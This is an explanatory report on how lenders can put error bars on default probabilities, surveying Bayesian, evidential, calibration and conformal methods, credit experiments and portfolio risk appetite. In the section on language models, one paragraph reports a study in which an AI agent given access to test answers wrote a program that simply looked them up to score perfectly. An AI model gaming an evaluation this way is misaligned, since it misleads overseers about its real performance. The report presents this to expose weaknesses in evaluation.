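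The first method is a Gaussian approximation. The lender finds the most probable weights $w_{MP}$ and calculates the matrix $A$ of second derivatives of the negative log posterior there, which measures how sharply the posterior falls in each direction. It then approximates the posterior with a normal distribution with mean $w_{MP}$ and covariance $A^{-1}$. For a logistic regression with a flat prior, $A^{-1}$ is the covariance matrix used to calculate the scorecard's error bar, so the method extends that error bar to networks. The number of entries in $A$ is the square of the number of weights, so 126 weights give 15,876 entries and 100,000 weights give ten billion. The approximation also covers only weights near $w_{MP}$, so the interval doesn't account for very different weights that may fit the loans equally well.

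Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Mbuvha and colleagues call hybrid Monte Carlo, draws weights from the posterior itself. The algorithm treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where low ground means high posterior probability. It gives the ball a random push and follows its path in small steps, using the slope at each step. It accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for the error in the simulated path. After thousands of rounds, the accepted weights form a sample from the posterior. Computing each slope takes a pass through the entire training set, so 1,000 rounds of 100 steps take 100,000 passes. The sample is exact only in the long run, and a shorter run can miss regions of plausible weights.

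Variational inference, which Borgohain and colleagues used, replaces sampling with optimisation. The modeller picks a family of simple distributions *q* and searches for the one closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$KL(q\,\|\,P) = \mathrm{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(w)}{P(w\mid D)}\right]$$

This measure penalises *q* heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for missing plausible weights, so the best *q* tends to be too narrow. For example, if two weights have a correlation of 0.9 in a normal posterior and *q* treats them as independent, each one's standard deviation is 44% of the correct value. Borgohain and colleagues therefore let *q* include some correlation through a small number of shared factors. With five factors and 10,000 weights, *q* has 70,000 parameters, compared with 50 million distinct entries for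 a full covariance matrix.

All three methods depend on the prior, which largely determines how wide the interval is when data are scarce. Borgohain and colleagues use a uniform prior. Mbuvha and colleagues give each characteristic its own prior and estimate the prior's width from the data, which shrinks the weights on irrelevant characteristics towards zero.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution in a single run. For default, a natural choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. The PD is α/(α + β), and the sum α + β can be read roughly as the number of past borrowers behind the estimate. Outputs of 6 and 94 give a PD of 6% with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, while outputs of 60 and 940 give the same PD with a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points.

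These two distributions fit the training data equally well, because each borrower either defaults or repays, and the probability of default, α/(α + β), is 6% under both. Training a network to maximise the likelihood of individual outcomes therefore doesn't favour either one. The width has to come from something else, usually a penalty that the modeller adds to discourage confidence on cases where the prediction was wrong.

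Dhiman (2023), in *UQ for Credit Risk Management*, used such a penalty to predict loss given default and found the results highly sensitive to its weight. In a simulation, Dhiman trained networks on inputs from 0 to 3 and tested them on inputs up to 4. Uncertainty should rise beyond 3, where the networks had no training data. It did with Dhiman's version, but stayed about the same with an existing evidential method. Lenders therefore can't assume that an evidential network will flag unfamiliar cases, although some can.

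Dhiman preferred this approach because Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles need so much computing and memory. The table compares typical workloads.

| Method | Training | Scoring one applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5 networks | 5 runs |
| Bootstrapped boosted trees | 200 models | 200 runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 network | 100 runs |
| Gaussian approximation | 1 network and its matrix *A* | 1 run and a matrix calculation |
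| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 100,000 passes through the data | 1,000 runs |
| Variational inference | 1 network with extra parameters | 100 runs |
| Evidential network | 1 network | 1 run |

The computing time for scoring hardly matters for a lender whose network is as small as the one Mbuvha and colleagues used. A thousand runs take about 120,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

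### Correcting the average

A model can produce a range of default probabilities and still be wrong on average. Borgohain and colleagues note that adding Bayesian layers to a network doesn't guarantee well-calibrated output. The usual remedy is recalibration, in which the lender uses borrowers kept out of the training data to fit a curve that maps the model's scores to default rates.

Platt scaling uses a logistic curve with two parameters, γ and δ:

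$$PD = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\gamma s+\delta)}}$$

It needs little data, but the curve may have the wrong shape. If the score *s* is already a correct probability, no choice of γ and δ leaves it unchanged, so Platt scaling can make a good model worse. Beta calibration avoids this by using a more flexible curve with three parameters:

$$\ln\frac{PD}{1-PD} = a\ln s - b\ln(1-s) + c$$

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, it returns the original probability.

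Isotonic regression assumes only that the PD never falls as the score rises (here a higher score means more risk). Suppose four groups of held-out borrowers, each with 100 people and listed in order of rising score, have 2, 6, 4 and 12 defaults. The default rate falls between the second and third groups, so the method pools them, and the PDs become 2%, 5%, 5% and 12%. The method overfits when data are scarce. For example, if the lowest-scoring group had ten borrowers and no defaults, its PD would be zero.

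Each of these curves turns a score into a single PD, with no error bar. If borrowers with a score of 8% default at a rate of 6%, recalibration changes 8% to 6% for all of them, however much information their files contain. The lender could put a confidence interval around the curve, but that interval would describe the average borrower with that score.

### Two probabilities instead of one

Venn–Abers predictors return a pair of probabilities, which is a range of sorts. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) describes the method, which adds the new applicant to the data twice, once as a repayment and once as a default, and runs isotonic regression each time. Suppose the applicant's score matches the third group in the example. If the applicant is counted as a repayment, the pooled group has 10 defaults among 201 borrowers, or 4.98%. If the applicant is counted as a default, it has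 11, or 5.47%.

Vovk and Petej prove that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, provided that all borrowers are independent draws from the same population. In the proof, the calibrated probability is the higher one for applicants who default and the lower one for those who repay, so the lender can't tell which to use until the outcome is known. The interval between the two isn't guaranteed to contain an individual's true PD. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes it as "guaranteed to contain the true probability", but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

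The simplest Venn–Abers predictor ignores all characteristics. With *k* defaults among *l* borrowers, it gives everyone the pair

$$\frac{k}{l+1}, \quad \frac{k+1}{l+1}$$

If 60 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, adding one more borrower would make the default rate 5.99% if that borrower repaid and 6.09% if they defaulted. When the borrowers differ in risk, the interval between these two rates may not contain any individual borrower's probability of default. It is also far too narrow to be a 95% confidence interval for the average probability, which would run from about 4.5% to 7.5%. The width of the interval is inversely proportional to the number of borrowers, while the error in a default rate shrinks only with the square root of that number.

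The gap is still useful for spotting thin data, and *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats it as a measure of estimation uncertainty. A lender can also convert the gap into a confidence interval for the default rate. If both fits pool the same borrowers, a gap of 0.5 percentage points implies a pool of about 200 borrowers. If ten of them defaulted, the Wilson interval is 2.7% to 9.0%.

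Many users merge the pair into one PD. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* uses

$$\hat p = \frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the lower and higher probabilities. This gives 5.4% for the applicant above, and a different formula in *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives practically the same result. Both lean towards the higher number when PDs are low, which matters in small pools. With nine borrowers and no defaults, the pair is 0% and 10% and the merged PD is 9.1% or 9.5%, so a lender with a 7.7% cut-off would refuse the applicant. The higher number is the same as Tasche's Bayesian estimate for portfolios with few defaults.

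The original method retrains the scoring model twice for every applicant. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, avoid this by training the model once and using separate borrowers for the isotonic step. They can then calculate the results for every possible score in advance, so scoring an applicant takes little more than a table lookup. The faster version loses some information because the scoring model is fixed. Its gap reflects only the isotonic step, while the gap in the original method also widens if adding one borrower changes the scoring model.

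*Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) extends the approach to numerical outcomes with no upper or lower limit by adding an element of conformal prediction.

### Why a prediction set is not an error bar

Conformal prediction builds the prediction sets mentioned earlier. Suppose a model gives every borrower a PD of 6%, and 60 of 999 held-out borrowers defaulted. For each possible outcome, the method calculates a p-value, which is the share of borrowers, including the new applicant, with an outcome at least as unusual. The p-value is (60 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 6.1%, for default and 100% for repayment. A 95% prediction set includes every outcome with a p-value above 5%, so the applicant's set is {default, repay}. A 90% set requires a p-value above 10%, so it is {repay}.

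Neither set gives a lender much information about the PD. The lender can't conclude from {default, repay} that the PD could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, or from {repay} that it is zero. The p-values don't help either, since they add up to 106% and, as Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, are not probabilities of the outcomes. Chau and colleagues also interpret uncertainty scores based on the p-values as measures of total uncertainty, which combines the randomness of the outcome with errors in the model.

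Prediction sets are more useful when there are many possible outcomes. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a patient who could have any of four diseases. If the set contains two of them, the doctor knows what to test for next. A loan has only two possible outcomes, default and repayment, so a set that contains both rules out neither.

The guarantee is also an average over all applicants. In a portfolio with a 3% default rate, predicting {repay} for everyone is right 97% of the time, which satisfies a 95% guarantee without separating safe applicants from risky ones. The guarantee also requires new applicants to resemble the held-out borrowers. Bellotti and Zhao describe a lender that builds a credit score on mostly older, predominantly male cardholders and then applies it to younger applicants, more of whom are women, and the guarantee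 would not carry over to this new group.

### Why a narrow interval needs assumptions

Conformal prediction is attractive because its guarantee holds for any model and any relationship between applicants' characteristics and default. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) proved that intervals for the PD itself can have the same kind of guarantee, containing the true PD for 95% of applicants whatever that relationship is. Barber also proved that these intervals remain wide however much data the lender collects.

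A method that puts error bars on default probabilities (PDs) without making assumptions has to work in very different worlds that produce the same data. Suppose no two applicants have exactly the same characteristics, which is nearly true if the model uses exact incomes and balances. In one world, everyone has a PD of 6%. In another, 6% of applicants are certain to default and the rest are certain to repay, but the two types are so finely mixed that no sample reveals a pattern. A lender that sees each profile only once can't tell these worlds apart, so the error bars have to allow for the second, where every true PD is either 0% or 100%.

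Barber calculated the minimum average length of a valid interval. If everyone's PD is *p*, no higher than 50%, and the interval may miss a share α of the time, with α below 50%, the minimum is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2\alpha} & \text{if } p \le \alpha \\[2ex] 1-\dfrac{\alpha}{2p} & \text{if } p > \alpha \end{cases}$$

For 95% intervals, this gives:

| True PD of every borrower | Minimum average length |
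|---|---|
| 1% | 10 points |
| 2% | 20 points |
| 6% | 58 points |
| 10% | 75 points |

The formula doesn't include the number of past borrowers, so the minimum interval length is the same for a lender with a hundred million loans as for one with a thousand. At a PD of 6%, Barber's shortest intervals would include a PD of 100% for one applicant in six.

A lender can reasonably dismiss the second world as absurd, but doing so assumes something about how default relates to borrowers' characteristics. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain that no finite sample can certify that this relationship is smooth. The large scorecard's interval of 5.9% to 6.1% is narrow because the regression assumes that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the characteristics. Bayesian networks and ensembles also rely on assumptions, such as the prior and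 the design of the network. Lenders should not believe a vendor who claims to guarantee narrow intervals for individual PDs without any assumptions.

The alternative is to aim for the average PD of a group. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, show that valid intervals which narrow with more data are possible if the model sorts borrowers into a limited number of groups. They also show that Platt scaling can't offer an assumption-free guarantee of calibration, even with unlimited data, because its output varies continuously. For a group of *n* borrowers fixed in advance, Angelopoulos and colleagues give an interval that extends

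$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the default rate. With 10,000 borrowers, a 95% interval is 6% plus or minus 1.4 points. An exact binomial interval is just as valid and runs from about 5.5% to 6.5%. A traditional rating grade can therefore have a guarantee that a neural network's individual PDs can't.

Scorecards that divide every characteristic into bins fall between these two cases. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, found that assumption-free intervals can shrink towards zero only if the effective number of distinct profiles is smaller than the square of the sample size. Ten characteristics with five bins each make about 9.8 million profiles, which is the square of 3,125. A lender with 105,000 loans has a sample well above 3,125, but the result doesn't establish how narrow its intervals would be. With hundreds of continuous variables,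 the number of profiles is practically unlimited.

These "assumption-free" intervals still rely on the assumption that borrowers are independent draws from one population. Grouping borrowers does not account for a recession that raises all their default probabilities at once.

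## What have experiments on credit data found?

Mbuvha and colleagues argued that lenders need to know how uncertain a PD is to judge the model's reliability and to assess their own risk appetite. They criticized tree-based models as well as neural networks for not providing this information. They randomly split 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, then trained three small Bayesian networks on 21,000 and tested them on the other 9,000.

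With a separate prior for each characteristic, the network trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached an AUC of 0.778, and the Gaussian approximation reached 0.775. Without separate priors, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network reached 0.708. Each AUC has a standard error between 0.006 and 0.007, so the two training methods ranked borrowers about equally well, and separate priors clearly improved the ranking.

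None of these results tests the uncertainty estimates. An AUC uses one PD per account, and the paper reports neither a calibration test nor a credible interval for any account. It also doesn't compare the model with an ordinary network or logistic regression. The experiment therefore doesn't support the argument for error bars, though the argument may be right.

Mbuvha and colleagues slightly prefer the Monte Carlo version because it seems to miss fewer defaulters, but two column labels in their published counts appear to be swapped. The counts add up to the same number of defaulters in the test set for all three models only if those labels are switched. With the labels switched, the Monte Carlo version missed 1,225 of the 1,979 defaulters, slightly more than the 1,207 missed by the Gaussian approximation.

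Later experiments have done much more to test whether PDs are right on average than to test whether their error bars are right.

### Are the PDs right on average?

Scorecards start with an advantage. A logistic regression sets its constant so that, over the borrowers used to fit it,

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

where $p_i$ is a borrower's PD and $y_i$ is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. The average PD therefore equals the default rate in the training data exactly, unless the modeller penalises the constant or reweights the borrowers. Boosted trees and neural networks come close to this if they train on log loss, but early stopping and other safeguards against overfitting can leave a gap. None of these models is certain to match the default rates of particular groups or of new borrowers.

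In 2017, Bequé, Coussement and colleagues published an empirical comparison of ways to calibrate scorecards. Borgohain and colleagues cite it when they name credit approval as a field that needs accurate probabilities. They compared a Bayesian network with an ordinary one, before and after recalibration, on 20 public datasets, two of which concern credit. German Credit has 1,000 people, 300 of them bad risks. Credit Approval has 653 people and records decisions on applications rather than defaults. The table shows the log loss on the 20% of each dataset that they held back for testing.

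| Method | Credit Approval | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.491 | 0.525 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.438 | 0.517 |
| With beta calibration | 0.523 | 0.517 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.898 | 0.533 |
| Bayesian network | 0.458 | 0.566 |

The Bayesian network came second on Credit Approval and last on German Credit. A model that gave everyone in the German data a 30% risk would score 0.611, and the Bayesian network improved on that score only about half as much as Platt scaling did. Isotonic regression overfitted badly on Credit Approval. It scored 0.898, which is worse than the 0.693 a model would get by giving everyone a 50% probability.

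Across 20 datasets and a simulated one, the Bayesian network had the best average rank, but its lead was clear only over isotonic regression. The two credit test sets contain about 130 and 200 people, so chance could explain differences of several hundredths. Log loss also reflects both calibration and discrimination. The experiment therefore gives lenders little reason to expect better-calibrated PDs from a Bayesian network than from an ordinary network with Platt scaling.

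Simulated borrowers allow a more exact test because their true PDs are known. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares boosted-tree models with these true PDs in data where about 9% of borrowers default. After Platt scaling, the average gap between PD and default rate across ten equal groups was at most 0.5 percentage points. The calibration slope, which comes from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's log-odds, was between 0.97 and 1.02. A slope of 1 means that the PDs are spread out by the right amount, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

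Because the true PDs are known, the predictions can also be checked for applicants whom the model would decline. A real lender couldn't do this because it has no outcomes for them. The average predicted PD for these applicants was 32% to 33%, compared with a true average of about 32%. On data where about half the borrowers defaulted, the results were less precise, with slopes of 0.87 to 1.14 and average gaps of 2 to 5 points.

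Default probabilities (PDs) are harder to estimate accurately for real loans from a later period. In *CredWise* (2026), a boosted-tree model's raw PDs for loans from 2018 differed from the observed default rates by an average of 29 percentage points, although only 15.75% of the borrowers defaulted. The model's Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.216, while giving every loan a PD equal to the overall default rate would score 0.133. A common cause of such errors is giving defaulters extra weight in training, which raises every PD.

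Platt scaling cut the average error to 5.9 points and the Brier score to 0.127. *CredWise* points out that this Brier score is only 4% better than the constant's. The comparison slightly favors the constant, because a lender wouldn't know the year's default rate in advance. But an average error of 5.9 points is more than a third of the default rate, whereas in the simulation with 9% defaults, the average error was about a twentieth of the rate.

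*Calibrated Credit Intelligence* (Nayak, 2026) compared more kinds of model on loans from Home Credit, a consumer lender, training on earlier weeks and testing on later ones. The average calibration error was 3.2 points for logistic regression, the usual scorecard method, 2.1 to 2.4 for three boosted-tree models and 2.0 for a Bayesian neural network. This ranking deserves little weight because the reported Brier scores, which range from 0.087 to 0.102, look wrong. A constant PD would beat all of them in any sample with a default rate below 9.6%, and the rate in this public dataset is only about 3%.

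The newest methods are tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on huge numbers of mostly synthetic tables. A lender gives the model its past loans and their outcomes, along with the new applications, and gets PDs back without any further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 classification methods on 14 default datasets. The recent foundation models, particularly TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, and their advantage was largest when samples were small or defaults were rare.

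Those are also the cases in which PDs are most uncertain, so the result matters for new products and low-default portfolios. However, it doesn't show that the models give better error bars, because the "predictive distribution" that Baesens and colleagues describe is just a single PD when the only outcomes are default and repayment. They also tested the models by cross-validation, which holds back parts of the same dataset, so the results provide little evidence of how reliable the PDs would be in later years.

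On current evidence, recalibrating a scorecard, a boosted-tree model or a neural network can make its PDs roughly right on average for borrowers like those used in the recalibration. No experiment here convincingly shows that one of these model types is better calibrated than the others after recalibration.

### When borrowers or the economy change

In *PDx*, Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) tested four kinds of model on peer-to-peer loans, US small-business loans and Indian two-wheeler loans. The table shows each model's AUC on held-out loans from the training period and on loans from a later period.

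| Loans | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer | 0.702, then 0.682 | 0.701, then 0.678 | 0.705, then 0.687 | 0.694, then 0.655 |
| Small-business | 0.757, then 0.748 | 0.879, then 0.882 | 0.924, then 0.936 | 0.796, then 0.785 |
| Two-wheeler | 0.700, then 0.664 | 0.725, then 0.687 | 0.684, then 0.650 | 0.731, then 0.681 |

The neural network's performance fell the most on all three datasets. For the two-wheeler loans, it had the highest AUC within the training period, but not later. Amed and colleagues conclude that logistic regression also deteriorates faster than trees, but these figures show this clearly only for the small-business loans.

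They then simulated a year or more of use. Without updates, the best peer-to-peer model fell to 0.679 by the twelfth month, compared with 0.701 with regular retraining. For small-business loans, the figures after twelve quarters were 0.889 without updates and 0.948 with retraining. The two-wheeler model fell to 0.599 without updates. The paper gives 0.725 for the retrained version but reports a gain of 3.1 points, so the correct figure is probably 0.630.

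These are all measures of ranking, but the default rates give some idea of what happened to calibration. Among the peer-to-peer loans, the rate was 18.6% in the training data and 11.8% in the simulated period of use. A model whose PDs still averaged 18.6% would have overstated the number of defaults by more than half, even though its ranking had barely changed. Among the two-wheeler loans, the default rate moved only from 17.7% to 17.1%, so the average PD could have stayed almost right while the model lost much of its ability to tell borrowers apart. A lender that monitors only the AUC or only the average default rate would miss one of these failures.

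Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, set a much harsher test using US mortgage records from Fannie Mae, a large mortgage company. The models had to predict which twelve-month-old loans would fall at least 90 days behind in the next 24 months. Of the loans made in 2004, 1.3% fell that far behind, compared with 9.8% for 2007 and 0.4% for 2010. Tan trained the models on loans made up to 2005 and tested them on loans made between 2007 and 2009.

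An ordinary error bar does not reflect the risk of such a change. If the 1.3% came from 40,000 independent loans, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2% to 1.4%, but the rate three years later was more than seven times as high.

Tan's main measure was again the AUC, but the results also show that an error bar can leave out an important source of error, in this case the random choices made in training. The experiment compared a boosted-tree model with a version that had three extra features, which a neural network had learned from each loan's monthly history. Tan repeated the comparison with different random seeds, the numbers that determine those random choices. The extra features significantly improved the AUC on the crisis loans with one seed for the boosted trees and significantly reduced it with another, both at the 95% confidence level.

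The intervals came from resampling the test loans with the trained models held fixed, so they left out the variation between training runs. Changing the random seed moved the basic model's AUC by up to 0.014 on the crisis loans. When Tan expanded the input from three monthly data series to six, the largest change fell to 0.001. A lender can easily detect this problem by training its model several times, but agreement between the runs wouldn't show that the PDs were right for the crisis.

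Tan found that adding unemployment and house prices to the model as ordinary inputs reduced the AUC by 0.002, but using them to control how the neural network weighed a borrower's payment history, for example how quickly old problems lost influence, raised it by 0.015 to 0.021. The gain was 0.006 to 0.013 when Tan repeated the experiment on loans from Freddie Mac, another mortgage company. Tan attributes the gain to better comparisons between loans made in different years. Recalibration couldn't have produced this improvement in time, because it needs defaults from the crisis itself.

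### One applicant, several equally accurate models

Many different models can predict default about equally well. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) uses an earlier term, the Rashomon set, for such a collection and proposes a measure of how much the models' scores for one person vary. Models whose performance on a test set is statistically indistinguishable can still give that person very different predictions. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that an applicant refused a loan by one model could reasonably question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved it. It cites Black, Raghavan and Solon, who call this a "crisis of justifiability".

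A rough calculation shows how much disagreement is possible between models that look almost the same. Suppose two models give log-odds that are normally distributed, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, and that the average applicant has a PD of 6%. If the correlation between the two sets of log-odds is *r*, then for applicants to whom one model gives 6%, the other model's log-odds have a standard deviation of

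$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.95, this is 0.31. The other model would give 95% of these applicants a PD between about 3.3% and 10.5%, and about one in five would be above the 7.7% cut-off. Blattner and Nelson found a correlation of 0.76 between a commercial score and their boosted trees. With that correlation, the range would be 1.8% to 19%, and about a third would be above the cut-off. This probably overstates the problem for models built on the same data, because Blattner and Nelson's two models used different characteristics.

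A lender can measure some of this disagreement with a deep ensemble. *Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence* (2022) uses one for credit scoring and also shuffles the training data differently for each network. The spread of the networks' predictions is only a lower limit on the disagreement, since an equally accurate boosted-tree model or scorecard could give a prediction outside it.

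Models can also agree and still be wrong. If two models use the same recorded characteristics and give an applicant 3% and 10%, at least one is wrong about the default rate among people with those characteristics. But if both give 6%, the true rate could still be 10%.

### Language models and known probabilities

*ProbabilityBench*, by Dai and colleagues, includes a credit test that uses simulated companies. A company defaults if its cash generation, cash buffer and access to refinancing, plus a random adjustment, total less than its debt payments. In the main comparison, the memo about each company leaves out the cash buffer and the adjustment. On average, 21.1% of companies default.

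Dai and colleagues gave 16 language models 25 example memos with their outcomes and asked for PDs on 900 new companies. Eight were ordinary generative models and eight were "decision models", which return a probability directly instead of writing an answer. To score a reported PD *q* against the true PD *p*, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

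The score is zero if the reported PD equals the true PD. Otherwise, it is the part of the expected log loss that a better forecast would avoid. For example, if a company's true PD is 12.3%, a reported PD of 6% scores 0.027. A model that gave every company a PD of 21.1% would average about 0.30.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a generative model from Anthropic, had the lowest average divergence in the credit test. Its list price per input token (a word or part of a word) was about a hundred times that of Perplexity Decider, the cheapest model. More expensive models were not consistently better, and the experiment didn't include any that cost more than $2 per million input tokens.

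Dai and colleagues also varied the number of examples for two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI and a decision model called Jev. In the credit test, both gave more accurate PDs as the number of examples rose from 0 to 50, and Jev improved more. But in a parallel test on peer review, Luna's average divergence rose from 0.199 without examples to 0.411 with 50, worse than the 0.36 that a constant probability would score. A lender therefore can't assume that showing a language model more past loans will improve the PDs.

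Another part of the study shows that scoring predictions against outcomes alone can be misleading. Dai and colleagues had an AI agent write a program to predict default and deliberately gave the agent access to the test answers. In one run, the agent's program looked up the answer for each memo and was right about all 500 companies. Even someone who knew the true PDs would expect to be right only 97.5% of the time. The program's expected accuracy was 96.1% when it was scored against the true PDs. Without the answer file, the program got 83.8% of the outcomes right and gave each company a PD of either 20% or 80%.

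These companies are much simpler than real borrowers. Their memos describe cash flow as "strong" or "weak", so the models don't have to infer it from accounts. Their 21% default rate is also far above that of most loan portfolios. The models returned a single PD for each company, so the comparison doesn't test their error bars.

### Have researchers shown that the error bars are right?

A scorecard's confidence intervals have their stated coverage only if their assumptions hold. The mortgage crisis in Tan's data violated at least one of these, the assumption that new borrowers resemble past ones. None of the experiments on real loans described here measured how often a scorecard's intervals contained later default rates.

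The evidence from neural networks is no stronger. Nayak calculates how much a Bayesian neural network's PD for an applicant varies between sets of weights, and suggests referring applicants with a high variance to an underwriter. But Nayak doesn't report whether PDs were less accurate for these applicants than for others, so a lender can't tell whether the referrals would be worth the cost.

Nagl and colleagues (2022) made the most direct attempt to separate the two kinds of uncertainty on credit data, though they studied the size of losses rather than PDs. In *Quantifying uncertainty of machine learning methods for loss given default*, they trained and tested an evidential network on data from 1,999 defaulted US bonds from 1990 to 2019. The average loss was 64% of the amount owed, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. A band of two standard errors of outcome uncertainty around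 the predictions contained almost all the actual losses in the training sample. The band for estimation uncertainty was much narrower, and Nagl and colleagues concluded that most of the uncertainty was irreducible.

That conclusion is plausible, because these losses come from market prices a month after default, which are hard to predict. But the two bands aren't directly comparable, because outcome uncertainty is measured in percentage points of loss, while the measure of estimation uncertainty depends only on a count of imaginary past observations. Expressing losses on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100 would make the outcome band a hundred times narrower and leave the estimation band unchanged.

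The band for estimation uncertainty also stayed about the same width for bonds from 2018 and 2019, which weren't in the network's training data. Nagl and colleagues explain that the network calculates the band from the bond's characteristics and economic conditions, so it should widen only when these take unusual values. They suggest using the band to detect structural changes, but it would probably miss a change in how familiar-looking bonds behave. The change in the two-wheeler loans may have been of this kind. Dhiman also predicted loss size, using a similar network on peer-to-peer loans.

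Even a correct result for losses wouldn't apply to default probabilities. As the ensemble example showed, outcome uncertainty dominates there simply because defaults are rare.

Dai and colleagues came closer to testing error bars for PDs by using a simulation, which can draw several outcomes for the same company. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 companies, with the cash buffer and the timing of debt repayments hidden, and divided companies into ten groups by predicted PD. Companies in the same group have different true PDs, and the researchers wanted to estimate how these were distributed. For each of 2,000 more companies, they drew several independent outcomes and recorded the share that were defaults.

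With two outcomes per company, the distribution of companies' default shares differed by only 0.017 on average from what unlimited data would have given, but by 0.144, or 14 percentage points, from the distribution of true default probabilities (PDs). Two outcomes can only produce a share of 0, ½ or 1. If every company in a group had a PD of 50%, a quarter would show no defaults and another quarter would show two, so the group would seem to contain very safe and very risky companies. The gap from the true PDs narrowed as the number of outcomes per company rose to 50.

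A real loan has only one outcome, so a lender can't use this method to find out how much PDs vary within a group. The lender has to rely on assumptions or collect more information about the borrowers. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that people with thin credit files have the most uncertain PDs, but none of these experiments tests error bars separately for them. None of the experiments sets error bars on PDs before a recession and checks them against the defaults that followed, either.

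## How does shared error affect a lender's risk appetite?

The mean PD is enough to decide on a single loan, but a lender's board is responsible for the whole loan book and has to consider bad years as well as average ones. The board therefore needs to know whether the PDs could all be wrong in the same direction.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, defines risk appetite in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) as the amount and types of risk an institution is willing to take to achieve its business plan. The institution's board approves a written statement of its risk appetite, and executives translate it into limits for business lines, products and regions. At most firms, the board also reviews and approves the limits themselves, according to a survey in the *Concentration Limit Frameworks White Paper* (2024)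 from IACPM, an association of credit portfolio managers. Under European guidelines, reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Credit Risk Appetite, Strategy and Credit Risk Limits*, banks should set limits for their total credit risk, for groups of loans with shared risk characteristics and for single borrowers.

### From a loss rate to a cut-off

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans of €10,000 each, and its board will accept at most a 5% chance of losing more than €5.4 million on defaults in a year. With an LGD of 60%, that loss corresponds to a default rate of 9%. On the payoffs used earlier (a gain of 5 per 100 lent on a repaid loan and a loss of 60 on a default), interest would cover most of that loss, leaving the lender down €850,000 for the year. To check whether it is within the board's limit, the lender needs the average PD of its loans and some idea of how far the actual default rate could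 differ from that average.

The lender then sets its score cut-off by choosing a maximum PD for new loans that keeps the average PD of approved applicants low enough to meet the board's limit. If it approves everyone with a PD below 7.7%, for example, the average might be 6%.

Caps on segments or products limit the lender's losses if one group defaults more than expected. If a segment with a PD of 10% makes up 20% of the book, and the other loans have a PD of 5%, the book's average PD is 6%. If the segment's true PD is 20%, the average rises only to 8%.

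The US online lender SoFi published a limit of this kind in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), where its finance chief gave a tolerance of 7% to 8% for net losses over the life of its personal loans. Loans made between late 2022 and mid-2025 had lost 4.64% so far, with 36% of the principal still unpaid. Loans from 2017, the last to come close to the tolerance, had lost 6.32% by the same point. To compare a lifetime tolerance with its PDs, a lender has to add up the expected losses for every year of the loan.

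### Ten thousand loans with one unknown PD

If all 10,000 loans have a PD of exactly 6% and default independently, the default rate has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{10{,}000}} = 0.24\%$$

A default rate of 9% would be more than twelve standard deviations above the mean, so the lender is well within its limit.

Now suppose that all the loans are to a new type of customer. They share one PD, which is 2% with a probability of two thirds and 14% with a probability of one third. The mean is still 6%. With *p* for the unknown PD and *N* for the number of loans,

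$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{default rate}) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{N}$$

Adding loans reduces only the second term. The first stays at 0.0032, which alone gives a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. The table also shows a case in which every borrower is like borrower B, with a PD of either 2% or 14%, but the borrowers' PDs are independent of each other.

| Number of loans | PD known to be 6% | Separate unknown PDs | One shared unknown PD |
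|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 points | 2.4 points | 6.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.24 points | 0.24 points | 5.7 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 points | 0.02 points | 5.7 points |

The first two columns are identical because, in both cases, each borrower has a 6% chance of default, independently of the others. Even very large errors in individual PDs don't make the portfolio riskier if the errors are unrelated to each other.

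With one shared PD, the default rate will be close to either 2% or 14%. The chance that it exceeds 9% is therefore about 33%, far above the 5% the board accepted. The expected loss on defaults is €3.6 million in all three cases, and the expected profit is €1.1 million. But with a shared PD, the lender has a one-in-three chance of losing about €4.1 million overall. Doubling the number of loans would double the expected profit and that potential loss.

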